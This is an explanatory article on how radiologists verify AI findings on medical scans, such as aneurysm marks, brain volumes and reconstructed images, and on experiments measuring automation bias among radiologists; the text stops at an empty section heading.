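# How radiologists check AI readings of medical scans, and how other doctors come to rely on results they cannot check

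## The path from scan to treatment decision

Radiologists are doctors who interpret images of the inside of the body to find disease and follow its course, and who report their findings to the doctor who requested the scan. Over the past decade, hospitals have added software that marks suspicious spots, measures them, moves urgent scans up the queue and, more recently, writes report text. Most of these programs are neural networks that their makers trained on earlier scans. An "AI reading" is any finding, measurement, priority flag or text that software produces from a medical image.

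The treating doctor, rather than the software or the radiologist, usually decides on treatment. This is the neurologist, surgeon or family doctor who ordered the scan or acts on its result. A software error can therefore get past both the radiologist and the treating doctor before it affects the patient, and these two doctors have very different chances of noticing it.

### Images and reports

An X-ray image records how much of a beam gets through the body. Bone stops more of it than lung does, so bone appears white. Mammography is a low-dose X-ray of the compressed breast. In computed tomography (CT), the X-ray source circles the patient and a computer combines the measurements into cross-sections. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) instead uses a strong magnet and radio waves. Protons in the body respond with signals, which a computer converts into images, according to NIST's *How Does an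 MRI Machine Work?* MRI does not use ionising radiation, as X-ray and CT do, according to *Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2022), a fact sheet from the US research institute NIBIB.

A chest X-ray consists of one or two images, while a CT or MRI exam can have hundreds. The radiologist scrolls through them on the PACS, the hospital system that stores and displays medical images, and then writes the report. *All About Your Radiology Report*, a patients' guide on RadiologyInfo.org, lists the report's usual parts: the type of exam, the reason for it, earlier scans for comparison, the technique, the findings and the impression. The findings describe the body region by region. The impression is the conclusion, which gives the most important findings, their possible causes and any recommendation for further tests. According to the guide, it is the most important part for the patient and the doctor.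 The report becomes final when the radiologist signs it.

None of the format's six sections is meant for recording what software, including AI, contributed. According to the guide's advice to patients, when a report doesn't mention a part of the body that the scan covered, this usually means the radiologist looked there and found no problem.

### Five jobs for software

Sorting the worklist, or triage, means moving scans with a suspected emergency to the top of the queue. It changes how long scans wait to be read and leaves the images unaltered. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review, cites a hospital where the mean time to a report on CT scans with a clot in the lung arteries fell from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes. It also cites a simulation in which the longest waits could grow unless the system had a safeguard. An urgent scan that the software fails to flag can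 wait longer as flagged scans move ahead of it.

Marking means drawing a contour or a coloured patch at a suspicious spot, usually on a copy of the image. Measuring yields a number, such as the diameter of a lesion or the volume of part of the brain. *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (Singh, Bapna and colleagues, 2025) sorted 1,016 US authorisations by what the software does. It found that this kind of quantitative analysis was the most common use, though its share had recently declined.

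Software can also write an AI draft, which is report text for a radiologist to edit and sign. Regulation of these drafts is less settled. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, has published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. It set a deadline of 19 October 2026 for comments on how to assess these devices before and after they reach the market. Software has the most independence in autonomous reading, where it issues a result without a radiologist reviewing that case.

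One product often does several of these jobs, and there are many products. Golshani and Joseph (2026), in *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations*, counted 1,430 records on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices up to December 2025. The agency's radiology panel had reviewed 1,094 of them (76.5%). Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, reported that six months later the list had grown to 1,614 entries, with 1,230 (76.2%) in radiology. About a quarter of the 1,614 entries, 399, are scanners and other imaging machines with AI built in. Users may notice the AI less in these machines than in a separate program.

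Each entry on the FDA's list is a permission to sell a product. A new version of a product can get its own entry, and when Alshahrani grouped the versions together, 1,195 devices remained. The list doesn't show how many hospitals have bought a tool or started using it, and the FDA describes the list as incomplete.

### Counting right and wrong answers

A brain aneurysm is a bulge in the wall of an artery. Between 2% and 7% of people have one, and most never notice it. If it bursts, the bleeding kills 25 to 50% of patients, according to estimates collected in *Worthwhile or Not?* (Mueller, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025). Suppose software reads the brain scans of 1,000 people, 30 of whom have an aneurysm. The counts in this table are invented.

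| | Aneurysm present (30) | No aneurysm (970) |
|---|---|---|
| Software flags the scan | 27 true positives | 194 false positives |
| Software does not flag the scan | 3 false negatives | 776 true negatives |

A false negative is a missed disease, and a false positive is a reported finding where there is no disease. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the software flags, here 27 of 30, or 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it clears, here 776 of 970, or 80%. Even at these rates, only 27 of the 221 flagged scans, about one in eight, contain an aneurysm. The other 194 are false positives, which outnumber the true positives because far more of the people scanned are healthy.

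Mueller and colleagues ran a commercial aneurysm tool over 1,761 routine brain scans from a university hospital in Munich, all from patients with no known aneurysm. It flagged 22.0% of the scans and placed 496 marks on them. Senior neuroradiologists, who specialise in the brain and its vessels, judged every mark. They called 37 certain aneurysms, 31 likely and 57 unlikely though possible, and they rejected the other 371. The tool was therefore right in 7.5% of its marks if only the certain aneurysms count, or in 25.2% if the likely and possible ones count too.

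In such a count, the evidence treated as the truth is called the reference standard. For blood vessels it is catheter angiography, in which a doctor threads a thin tube into the arteries and injects a dye. But *Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection, Rupture-Risk Prediction, and Prognosis Evaluation* notes that the procedure is too invasive for large-scale screening. Researchers therefore often use expert opinion instead, as the Munich team did.

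This affects how far one can trust the tool's sensitivity in Munich, 97.4% for certain aneurysms (37 of 38). The experts re-read every marked scan, but they saw an unmarked scan only if it fell into a random sample of 75 scans from each of two patient groups. Aneurysms that the software missed on other scans were not counted, so the true sensitivity is probably lower. In Lausanne, where radiologists had annotated and double-checked all 100 test scans, Di Noto, Jankowski and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 74% (35 of 47 aneurysms) for their own model (*Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection*, 2025). The software and the patients also differed, so the counting method alone cannot explain the gap.

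The harm from a wrong AI reading depends on how people respond to it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence, or to stop looking when the machine flags nothing. Knowable Magazine uses a separate term, automation complacency, for trusting a machine that has overlooked something. Researchers have measured automation bias by showing radiologists incorrect AI results.

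### Three things called "validation"

A maker, a hospital and a radiologist can all say that they have validated an AI reading and mean entirely different work.

The maker tests its product before approval. In the United States, 1,212 of the 1,230 radiology entries took the 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Nine went through premarket approval, the route for high-risk devices, which requires evidence of safety and effectiveness. Another nine took the De Novo route, for devices of low to moderate risk that have no predecessor. Studies that Alshahrani reviews found that many of the 510(k) chains of equivalence lead back to devices without AI, and that makers' evaluations mostly used past scans from a single site.

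Regulators also approve a program for a stated use. The FDA cleared one program to flag aneurysms larger than 5 mm on CT scans. The hospital in *Inconsistency of AI in intracranial aneurysm detection* used the same program under the European CE mark with no size limit, so its results there included aneurysms of 5 mm or smaller, which the FDA clearance did not cover.

In local validation, a hospital tests a tool on its own patients and scanners before using it. In the Munich study, the same software flagged 26.5% of scans from the general radiology department's 1.5-tesla machines but 17.8% of those from a stronger 3-tesla scanner in another department (the tesla is the unit of magnetic field strength). The experts rejected 79.0% of the marks in the first group and 67.6% in the second. The scanner may not fully explain the difference, since the general radiology patients were also older, with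 a median age of 64 against 45. Whatever the cause, a hospital that tested the tool in only one department would have misjudged how many false marks to expect in the other.

The case check is the radiologist's review of an AI reading for one patient. Earlier testing cannot replace it, because a tool that finds 37 of 38 certain aneurysms may still miss the one in this patient's scan. Case checks also cannot replace testing. A radiologist who correctly dismisses ten false marks in a morning learns something about the tool's false positives but almost nothing about its sensitivity, because an aneurysm that both the tool and the radiologist missed goes unrecorded. Even agreement between the two is weak evidence if the radiologist relied on the tool's mark.

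### One small aneurysm, from scanner to neurologist

A hypothetical 62-year-old woman with recurring dizziness follows the same route as patients at Munich and Lausanne. Her neurologist orders a brain MRI that includes an MR angiogram, a series of images that shows the arteries. She has an undetected 3 mm aneurysm on the left middle cerebral artery. The neurologist's request does not mention aneurysms, which is normal. Among the general radiology patients whose scans the Munich experts re-read, 96.7% of the requests contained no direct question about aneurysms.

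The technologist who runs the scanner meets the patient, asks about implants and notices whether she lies still. The scan is a time-of-flight angiogram, which shows moving blood as brighter than the surrounding tissue. A 3 mm bulge would be about three image points wide on the older Munich machines, where each point measured 1 mm, and about six on the stronger scanner, where each measured 0.5 mm. Turbulent blood flow and movement by the patient can both distort the picture. Everyone who handles the scan later has only the images, and has to work out from a blur that she moved.

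The software gets less than that. In Munich, the researchers exported the scans with the patients' names removed, and the program analysed only the angiogram. It graded the image quality and then looked for shapes that resembled an aneurysm. The PACS then received a copy of the angiogram with the detections highlighted, and a table of their diameters and volumes. The Lausanne model drew a red contour around each candidate and put a probability beside it. Di Noto and colleagues call these probabilities uncalibrated, so a label of 37% does not mean that 37 in 100 such marks are real. On one of their example scans, a real aneurysm was labelled 37% and a false one 22%. Candidates that score too low are not displayed. If the woman's scan comes back without a mark, nobody can tell from it whether the bulge scored just below the threshold or was not detected at all.

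The radiologist sees more of the evidence than anyone else involved, including the original angiogram from three directions, the other MRI series, the neurologist's question, any earlier scans and the software's marked copy. At this stage, the radiologist usually cannot see the patient, the candidate spots the software rejected, or why it marked one spot and not another. If the software has marked the bulge, the radiologist has to decide whether it is an aneurysm or a harmless variant. One Munich patient had catheter angiography for a suspicious spot that proved to be an infundibulum, a widening where a branch leaves the artery, and she needed no follow-up.

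When the software leaves an aneurysm unmarked, detection depends on the radiologist's own search. In the Munich scans, the software missed one certain aneurysm, which measured 2.7 mm, and the radiologist who first read the scan had reported it. But the original reports, which radiologists had written without the tool, missed 14 of the 17 certain aneurysms in the general radiology group. The comparison is somewhat unfair to these radiologists, because they were answering other clinical questions, whereas the experts who set the reference standard were looking for aneurysms and could see the software's marks.

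The neurologist receives the final report, which may describe a 3 mm aneurysm on the left middle cerebral artery and recommend another scan in a year. The report normally omits the marked copy, the probability and the spots that the radiologist dismissed. If the aneurysm is missing from the report, the neurologist reads that nothing explains the dizziness and assumes the arteries are normal. The wording would be the same whether the radiologist had searched every branch or had relied on an AI result that marked nothing.

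Treatment then depends on details that the neurologist takes from the report. Doctors estimate the risk of rupture with scores such as PHASES, which calculates a five-year risk from factors including the aneurysm's size and location and the patient's age. An error in the measured diameter can therefore affect the choice between monitoring the aneurysm with repeat scans and operating to clip it or close it from inside the artery. For a 32-year-old man in Munich with a confirmed aneurysm of at most 2 mm, the specialists saw some case for treatment, but the final decision was to scan him again after several years and have him stop smoking.

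Caution also means more tests. Mueller and colleagues calculated that routine use of the software would lead to a recommendation for further imaging in one of every 24 scans, and would find a probable aneurysm for which treatment was at least arguable in one of every 221. Roughly nine patients would be sent for another scan or catheter imaging for each one who might benefit from an operation.

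## What a radiologist must do to check each kind of AI output

The work of checking an AI result on a scan depends on the type of output, whether it arrives before the radiologist starts reading, and whether the radiologist can hide it. A radiologist can check a circle around a suspected aneurysm by looking inside it, but can't check a left hippocampus volume of 3.1 ml by looking at any single spot.

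### From the scanner to the reading list

*Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, a 2026 consultation draft from the Royal College of Radiologists, the UK's professional body for radiologists, describes the route in detail. When the scan ends, the radiographer marks the exam as completed in the radiology information system (RIS), which holds the requests, reading lists and reports. This starts the analysis. An AI platform, a separate system that can run many tools, copies the images from the PACS, analyses them, returns the results and later deletes its copies. Marks and measurements go to the PACS in DICOM, the standard format for medical images. The names of suspected abnormalities, such as "fracture" or "haemorrhage", also go to the RIS as text.

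The platform then notifies the RIS that the analysis is complete, and the exam moves to the radiologists' reading list. According to the draft, this notice is essential for patient safety. Without it, a radiologist who opens a scan and finds no marks can't tell whether the software detected nothing, crashed or is still running.

Scans can reach an AI program in different ways. In a study protocol on clots in the lung arteries, *Artificial intelligence to improve the detection and risk stratification*, a program called an orchestrator receives scans from the PACS or straight from the scanner and uses computer vision to identify the anatomy. In the prostate MRI project described in *Research-based clinical deployment of artificial intelligence algorithm for prostate MRI*, an expert radiologist read and reported each exam before a radiologist picked three series of images and sent them to the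 AI server. The results came back to the PACS, where the team compared them with the expert's reading.

A radiologist who uses several AI tools may have to look for their results in several places. Imaging Technology News' *Taming AI Sprawl in Radiology* (2026) describes a chest CT for which one tool writes its findings into the PACS, another posts a risk score in its own worklist, and a third requires a separate login. The results arrive at different points in the reading, and each tool has its own definition of "urgent". Results can also be missing when the radiologist opens the scan. Tejani, Kohli and colleagues (2026) write in *AI for Radiology*, a primer for radiologists, that users of these tools should understand why this happens.

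The treating doctor may have access to the same PACS. IHE-Europe (2025), part of an international initiative on how medical systems exchange data, drew two versions of the path AI results take. In one, treating doctors can open AI results that nobody has assessed. In the other, someone first assesses the AI findings, and the system distributes only signed-off results.

### Marks, layers and text

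A finding can reach the screen in several formats, which differ in how easily the radiologist can see what lies underneath.

| Format | What the radiologist sees | Can the radiologist hide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Secondary capture | An extra image with the marks drawn into it | No, the marks are part of that image |
| Overlay or presentation state | Lines, arrows or labels on top of the original image | Yes |
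| Segmentation object | A coloured area over every image point that the software assigned to a structure or lesion | Yes, if the PACS supports the format |
| Structured report | Text and numbers in labelled fields, such as a diagnosis or a diameter | Yes, if the PACS supports the format |

The radiologist can turn off a mark on a switchable layer to see the tissue beneath it, but with a secondary capture has to find the same slice in the original series, which remains in the PACS without marks. The Royal College of Radiologists prefers segmentation objects and structured reports, but its draft still accepts secondary capture for now, perhaps because of the viewers that hospitals already own. The review *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* reports that PACS viewers do not uniformly support the preferred formats, and that some systems still depend on secondary captures or on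 a manufacturer's own overlays. IHE's technical profile *AI Results* is meant to fix this by defining the minimum that a viewer must display to count as "AI-ready".

Structured reports are older than the current AI tools. Radiology Today notes that hospitals have long used them to transmit ultrasound measurements and CT doses. Their labelled fields let a number pass into the radiologist's report without anyone typing it. In *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting*, which uses screening for fatty liver as its example, the radiologist opens a report template and the software fills in its density values for the liver and spleen. This saves time and avoids typing errors, but it also removes a step that made the radiologist at least read each number.

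### A marked spot

To check a mark, the radiologist goes to that place on the original images, scrolls through the neighbouring slices, views the spot from other directions and compares it with any earlier scan. On CT scans of the head, false marks for bleeding often have recognisable causes, including calcium deposits beside the falx (the membrane between the halves of the brain), streaks near the skull and blur from movement. A scan from last year can help distinguish calcium from fresh blood, because calcium usually looks the same on both scans.

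Radiologists can also check simple measurements directly. One tool in the lung-clot protocol calculates the ratio between the sizes of the right and left ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, because a clot can strain the right side. A radiologist can check this ratio by measuring the chambers with the ruler in the PACS. They can check the liver densities in the report template just as easily, by placing a measuring circle on the liver and reading off the average.

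Each check may be quick, but a department has to do many of them. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection and triage tools can slow radiologists down by making them track down every detection and decide whether it is true.

*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, 2026) surveyed radiologists at a national US teleradiology practice, where they read scans remotely. The practice used an FDA-cleared program that highlights suspected bleeding on head CTs. Sixty-five radiologists answered, including 23 neuroradiologists. Only 12 of the 65 (18.5%) agreed that false alerts were infrequent enough to be acceptable, and only 7 (10.8%) agreed that the program had reduced their reading time.

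The main survey item, which the researchers had chosen in advance, was whether the extra time spent on false alerts outweighs the benefits. Twenty-two of the 65 radiologists (33.8%) agreed. Agreement was more common among neuroradiologists (12 of 23) than among the others (10 of 42). This result is less damning than the one on false alerts, because two-thirds of the respondents disagreed or were neutral. Twenty-three of the 65 thought the tool made them less likely to overlook a subtle bleed on a busy shift, but only 19 would recommend keeping it.

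Only 21 respondents agreed that the program correctly identifies most bleeds. They were giving their impressions, not measuring the program's sensitivity, and the rarity of bleeding may have influenced their answers. Del Gaizo cites earlier work on this "accuracy paradox", in which a good tool seems inaccurate because most of its alerts are false, as in the invented aneurysm example.

Half of the respondents trusted the AI reading when it matched their own, but only two of the 65 trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. This suggests that few would accept a false mark without question, but it also limits how much the tool can help, since it can correct radiologists only when its reading differs from theirs. Even so, twenty respondents said that frequent false alerts made them second-guess their decisions, and some described extra consultations with colleagues.

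These figures reflect opinions at one practice about one product. The survey was voluntary, Del Gaizo gives no response rate, and radiologists who disliked the tool may have been more likely to answer. The survey is good evidence that false alerts annoy radiologists, but the researchers did not time anyone's reading, so it is weak evidence of how many minutes the alerts add.

### A scan with no mark

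When the software marks nothing, the radiologist can confirm the result only by reading the whole scan as if the software had not run.

In the invented example of 1,000 brain scans, the software left 779 scans unmarked, and 3 of them contained an aneurysm. A radiologist who searched every unmarked scan perfectly would find one missed aneurysm for about every 260 scans. The tool saves no reading time on these scans if the radiologist searches them fully, but a shorter search makes the patient depend more heavily on the software's sensitivity.

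A clean result also covers only the conditions that the tool can detect. A program for bleeding, fractures and strokes can work perfectly and leave a brain tumour unmarked. A tool may also cover only some cases of a disease, as with the aneurysm program that the FDA cleared only for bulges larger than 5 mm. The radiologist therefore has to know which tools ran on the scan and what each one was built to find, and has to look for everything else without AI help.

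In the teleradiology survey, 4 of the 65 radiologists agreed that they tend to look less thoroughly at scans the AI has labelled negative. Del Gaizo warns against taking this as a measure of their behaviour, because respondents may not want to admit the habit. They may also not notice it. Experiments that count missed findings are a better guide.

### Brain and lesion volumes from MRI

Doctors use brain volumes when assessing patients for dementia and movement disorders, in which certain regions shrink. Radiologists traditionally graded the shrinkage by eye, with scales such as the Medial Temporal Lobe Atrophy Scale. *Volumetry of Selected Brain Regions* calls this method highly subjective. The software replaces the grade with a measured volume, which looks more objective but is harder for the radiologist to verify.

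A 3D scan is made up of small cubes called voxels, often 1 mm along each side. In a step called segmentation, the software labels voxels as part of a structure such as the left hippocampus, which is important for memory. It then calculates the structure's volume by multiplying the number of those voxels by the volume of one voxel, so 3,500 voxels of 1 cubic millimetre make 3.5 ml. The multiplication is trivial, so an error in the volume usually comes from the segmentation or the scan itself.

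If the software supplies the segmentation, the radiologist can therefore review it by laying the coloured area over the original scan and scrolling through it in three directions. This shows large failures, such as an area that extends into a neighbouring structure or misses one end of the hippocampus. The radiologist can also look for blur from movement and check whether the measurement fits the general appearance of the brain. If a hippocampus looks full but the software reports severe shrinkage, either the radiologist's impression or the software's measurement is wrong.

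Smaller errors escape this review. If the hippocampus were a 3.5 ml ball, its radius would be about 9.4 mm, and software that placed the boundary half a millimetre too far inward everywhere would underestimate its volume by about 15%. The error would be larger for a real hippocampus, which is longer and thinner than a ball. Half a millimetre is half a voxel, and the edge of a real hippocampus is not sharp enough for a person to see that the boundary is wrong. For a round lesion 5 mm across, such as a small patch of multiple sclerosis, the same shift would remove about half the volume. The radiologist can count such lesions and compare two scans to look for new ones, but cannot confirm their total volume by eye.

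Two programs can also draw the boundary differently without either making an obvious mistake. In *Automated hippocampal volume measurement*, Biafore, Docampo and Duca (2025) ran two programs, HIPS and volBrain, on normal MRI scans of 50 people aged 25 to 75. The correlation between the two sets of hippocampal volumes was at least 0.96, where 1 would be perfect, but one program tended to give higher volumes than the other.

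Two programs' volumes can correlate highly despite such a bias because correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. If one program always gave a volume 10% below the other's, the correlation would be exactly 1. If a patient's first scan went through the higher-reading program and the second through the lower-reading one, the patient would seem to have lost 10% of the hippocampus between visits. Both segmentations might look fine on screen, so the radiologist can catch the error only by noticing that the hospital has changed its software.

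The problem extends to products that hospitals already use. In *Comparative Analysis of Four Commercially Available Artificial Intelligence Software for Brain Volumetry*, Saltarelli, Di Cerbo and colleagues (2026) ran four commercial programs on the same MRI scans of 47 adults with tremor, so neither the scanner nor the patient could explain any differences in the results. They were concerned that such differences may prevent doctors from using absolute volumes from different programs interchangeably.

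The scanner can change too. Magnet strength, manufacturer and scan settings all affect the contrast between grey and white matter, and therefore where software finds the boundary. Researchers can separate this effect from real shrinkage by scanning the same person twice within a short time. The brain has not changed, so any difference between the volumes is measurement error. Bürkle, Nazzal and colleagues (2025) did this with several scanners and programs in *Scan-rescan reliability assessment of brain volumetric analysis across scanners and software solutions*.

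A radiologist with a single patient's scan cannot repeat that experiment, but can check that the earlier and later scans came from the same scanner, with the same settings and the same software version. If any of these differ, the report should not present a small change as shrinkage. Even when they all match, a change means little unless it is larger than the tool's usual error between repeat scans, which the hospital needs to measure by testing.

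### Images that a neural network reconstructs

All the outputs so far come with an original image, but reconstruction software produces the image itself from the MRI scanner's raw measurements. Taking fewer measurements shortens the scan, but the usual calculation then leaves noise or overlapping ghost images. A neural network trained on earlier scans can estimate a clean image from the incomplete measurements.

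That estimate combines the patient's data with patterns from other people's scans. It can smooth away a small abnormality that was rare in the training data, or add a detail that resembles normal anatomy but isn't there. In an ordinary scan, poor data make the picture grainy, so the radiologist knows to be careful. A network can remove the grain without recovering the missing information. Even a small error of this kind could hide a 3 mm aneurysm that is only three image points wide.

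The evidence on how often this affects a diagnosis is thin. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a 2026 review, describes a related use on brain MRI, in which networks imitate the effect of a larger dose of contrast agent, the injected dye that makes some lesions stand out. One network turned low-dose images into the equivalent of full-dose ones. The review warns that artefacts from this network could mask disease, and that artefacts from a second network could obscure faint lesions. The study of the first network used existing scans and tested one scanning protocol, and the study of the second had a limited group of patients.

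These networks estimate how tissue would have looked with more dye, which goes beyond cleaning up a fast scan, so the warning applies only partly to ordinary reconstruction. It also describes a risk but gives no error rate. To measure that rate, researchers need to scan the same patients both ways and compare what radiologists find.

Hospitals can sometimes provide a partial comparison. *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* recommends setting up the PACS to show a network's CT images beside conventional reconstructions. A structure that appears in only one of the two is suspect, although noise in the conventional version may hide a faint lesion. The radiologist also has to know which images came from the network, but the review notes that manufacturers label their series inconsistently, which makes them harder for the PACS to identify. For a shortened MRI scan, a conventional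 image from the same data would contain the noise and ghosting that the network is meant to remove. A full-length scan would be a better comparison, but there normally isn't one, because the scan was shortened to avoid making it.

The radiologist can still compare the image with the other series in the exam. A real lesion often shows up on more than one type of MRI image, and the scanner collects separate measurements for each. An odd structure that appears on only one series may justify a repeat scan without the network. This check helps mainly with invented detail, which the radiologist can see and question. If the network has erased a lesion, nothing on that image prompts the radiologist to look for it on the other series.

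### The Royal College's rules for showing AI results

The consultation draft sets out how hospitals should install the tools so that individual cases are easier to check. Latest Health News (2026), a library service's bulletin, announced in October that the College had published the final guidance, which replaces the first edition of 2021. The provisions described here come from the draft, and the College may have changed them in the final edition.

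Under the draft, every AI result comes with a declaration that lists the abnormalities the software looked for on that scan and gives the sensitivity and specificity for each. This addresses part of the problem with unmarked scans, because the radiologist no longer has to remember what each tool covers. But the radiologist cannot work out from sensitivity and specificity alone how often a mark will be right, because that also depends on how common the disease is among the hospital's own patients.

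The two MRI cases fit the draft poorly. Sensitivity and specificity describe yes-or-no answers, but a brain volume needs a margin of error. The draft covers the analysis of images the scanner has already produced, so reconstruction is outside its scope.

Another standard requires the AI analysis to be complete and available on the PACS before a radiologist starts to interpret the images. The Royal College of Radiologists already had this rule in 2021. In the teleradiology survey, seven of the 65 respondents complained of late or missing results, and one wrote that an AI image "could potentially 'frame' me". A result that arrives after the radiologist has signed the report creates extra work and may reveal a missed bleed when the treating doctor has already acted. But if radiologists must wait for the AI, a slow platform delays the reading of every scan that depends on it. The draft sets no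 time limit after which a scan should go to the radiologist without its AI result.

A draft from the Royal College of Radiologists says that trainees should form their own interpretation before they see the AI analysis, so that they learn to find disease themselves. This is meant to avoid anchoring bias, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one encounters. The College therefore prefers marks that a trainee can keep switched off during the first reading and reveal afterwards. Secondary captures do not allow this, and the draft says that trainees cannot "unsee" them, but it still accepts them as a format.

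The two rules are compatible in principle, because a result can be ready in the PACS without being visible. But under the draft, the names of suspected abnormalities should also appear in the RIS, where radiologists can sort their reading lists by them. A trainee who picks a head CT from a list headed "haemorrhage" knows the AI result before opening the first image, even with every mark switched off. To keep the first reading independent, the hospital would also have to hide that column and accept that an urgent scan's place at the top of the list may reveal the result.

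Under the draft, only trainees have to read a scan first with the AI result hidden. Qualified radiologists can be anchored too, and the draft includes a warning about this for when they return to a report after a late AI result. Extending the rule to them would mean reading each scan once without the AI result and again with it, which conflicts with the draft's requirement that AI add no extra burden. Whether the second look is worth the time depends on how much seeing the AI result changes what radiologists find.

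## How often radiologists catch a wrong AI result

To measure how much wrong AI results sway radiologists, researchers give them scans that the AI has misread and for which the correct reading is known. In the better experiments, the same radiologists also read the scans without AI, with weeks between the two readings so that they forget the images. Researchers need this comparison because radiologists misread some difficult scans even without AI.

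*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment that used this method before today's neural networks. It tested computer-aided detection (CAD), an earlier kind of program that marked suspicious spots on mammograms. When CAD had missed a cancer, readers who saw its output reported cancer in 21% of cases, compared with 46% for a separate group of readers without CAD.

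### Simulated AI on mammograms and chest X-rays

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) reported the most alarming results. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes the experiment. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

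When the AI's suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists graded 19.8% of the mammograms correctly, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%. When it was right, all three groups graded about 80% correctly. Imaging Technology News quotes Dratsch as saying he was surprised that the AI's judgments had affected even highly experienced radiologists.

These percentages are a poor guide to what happens in a working hospital. The researchers prepared the suggestions themselves, without using an AI, and 30% of those in the main set were wrong, which Sánchez considers far above the error rate of tools in clinical use. The 80% baseline comes from mammograms with correct suggestions, so it includes any help those suggestions gave, and the fall from 80% probably overstates the harm of wrong suggestions compared with unaided reading. The experiment does show that radiologists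 will follow wrong advice on a question they can't settle by measuring something on the screen.

Bernstein and colleagues had six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart, and decide each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT. Half of the patients had lung cancer. In the first session, the radiologists read the X-rays without AI. In the other three, each image carried the label "Normal" or "Abnormal", supposedly from an AI program, though one of the researchers had chosen every label. Twelve labels were wrong, four for patients with cancer and eight for healthy patients. One radiologist doubted that the labels came from AI, so the analysis includes only the other five.

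In some sessions, the researchers told the radiologists that the AI result would stay in the hospital's file, and in another that it would be deleted. In the last session, a box outlined the suspicious area on images labelled abnormal.

| Session | Cancers labelled normal: share missed | Healthy patients labelled abnormal: share sent for CT |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
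| AI result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

When the radiologists believed the file would keep the AI result, they sent slightly more healthy patients for a CT than when they believed it would not. The difference in missed cancers could be due to chance. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists are less willing to disagree with software when the disagreement is recorded. Nobody in the experiment could be sued, so the effect may be larger in practice.

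The radiologists also missed fewer cancers in the session with boxes, even though cancers labelled normal had no box. The researchers attribute this to boxes saving effort on the abnormal images, which leaves more attention for the rest. But this session always came last, when the radiologists were seeing the X-rays for the fourth time, so practice may account for some of the gain. Each session also had only 20 readings of mislabelled cancers, from five radiologists reading four cancers each. The percentages are estimates from a statistical model and have wide margins. The 33.0% could plausibly be anything from 21.5% to 46.9%.

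### False marks on brain arteries

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, tested a product called mdbrain on the type of scan that the hypothetical woman with dizziness had. Nine radiologists in Munich read twenty scans from an outpatient practice that routinely uses the program. It had put at least one false mark on ten of the scans and only correct marks on the other ten. The false marks were on harmless anatomy, such as a loop in an artery or an infundibulum.

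Each radiologist read every scan twice, once with the marks and once without, on average 45 days apart. Half of the scans in each session had marks, so practice could not favour reading with or without them. The radiologists did not know the purpose of the study. Before the first session, the researchers showed them five correct marks to build trust and told them to look at the marks before the original images.

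The radiologists rated each section of artery from 1 (certainly no aneurysm) to 4 (certainly an aneurysm). They also recommended either no follow-up, another MRI or catheter angiography. The table gives the results without AI first, then with AI. Each group had three radiologists, so ten false marks gave 30 readings per group.

| | Trainees with up to a year of neuroradiology | Qualified radiologists | Qualified neuroradiologists |
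|---|---|---|---|
| Falsely marked spots rated "certainly no aneurysm" | 19, then 7 of 30 | 18, then 14 of 30 | 19, then 19 of 30 |
| Falsely marked spots for which they advised follow-up | 10, then 22 of 30 | 11, then 12 of 30 | 11, then 9 of 30 |
| Real aneurysms found | 69%, then 100% | 97%, then 97% | 94%, then 97% |
| Specificity per patient | 81%, then 66% | 70%, then 79% | 88%, then 94% |
| Mean reading time | 228, then 164 seconds | 157, then 126 seconds | 154, then 118 seconds |

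The false marks led trainees to advise follow-up for more than twice as many harmless spots. All of the extra recommendations were for an MRI, so the patients would have faced another scan and some worry, but not a catheter procedure. The marks had little or no measurable effect on the two qualified groups. Some of the harmless spots look like aneurysms even without a mark, and the most experienced radiologists advised follow-up for nine of the 30 with AI and eleven without it.

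The trainees also benefited most from the marks, finding every real aneurysm with them and only 69% without. But Kim and colleagues had selected the scans for their correct and false marks, so the experiment is little help in judging how readers handle aneurysms that the software misses. An aneurysm counted as real if two senior neuroradiologists agreed on it, and only one scan had a catheter angiogram to confirm their reading. So a trainee who suspected an aneurysm at a "false" mark may occasionally have been right.

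This experiment is more realistic than the earlier ones in one respect. It included many false marks, as did Mueller and colleagues' routine scans in Munich. But 78% of the Munich scans had no mark, whereas every scan in the experiment had one, so the nine radiologists never had to stay alert through a long run of unmarked scans.

Their comments suggest that this could be a problem. Many assumed that the maker had tuned the program for high sensitivity, and they worried little about aneurysms it might miss. They also said that such software encourages complacency. Two said they would feel compelled for legal reasons to follow up a marked spot even if they doubted it was an aneurysm, so a patient could be sent for another scan because of a doubtful mark.

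### Cancers that the software leaves unmarked

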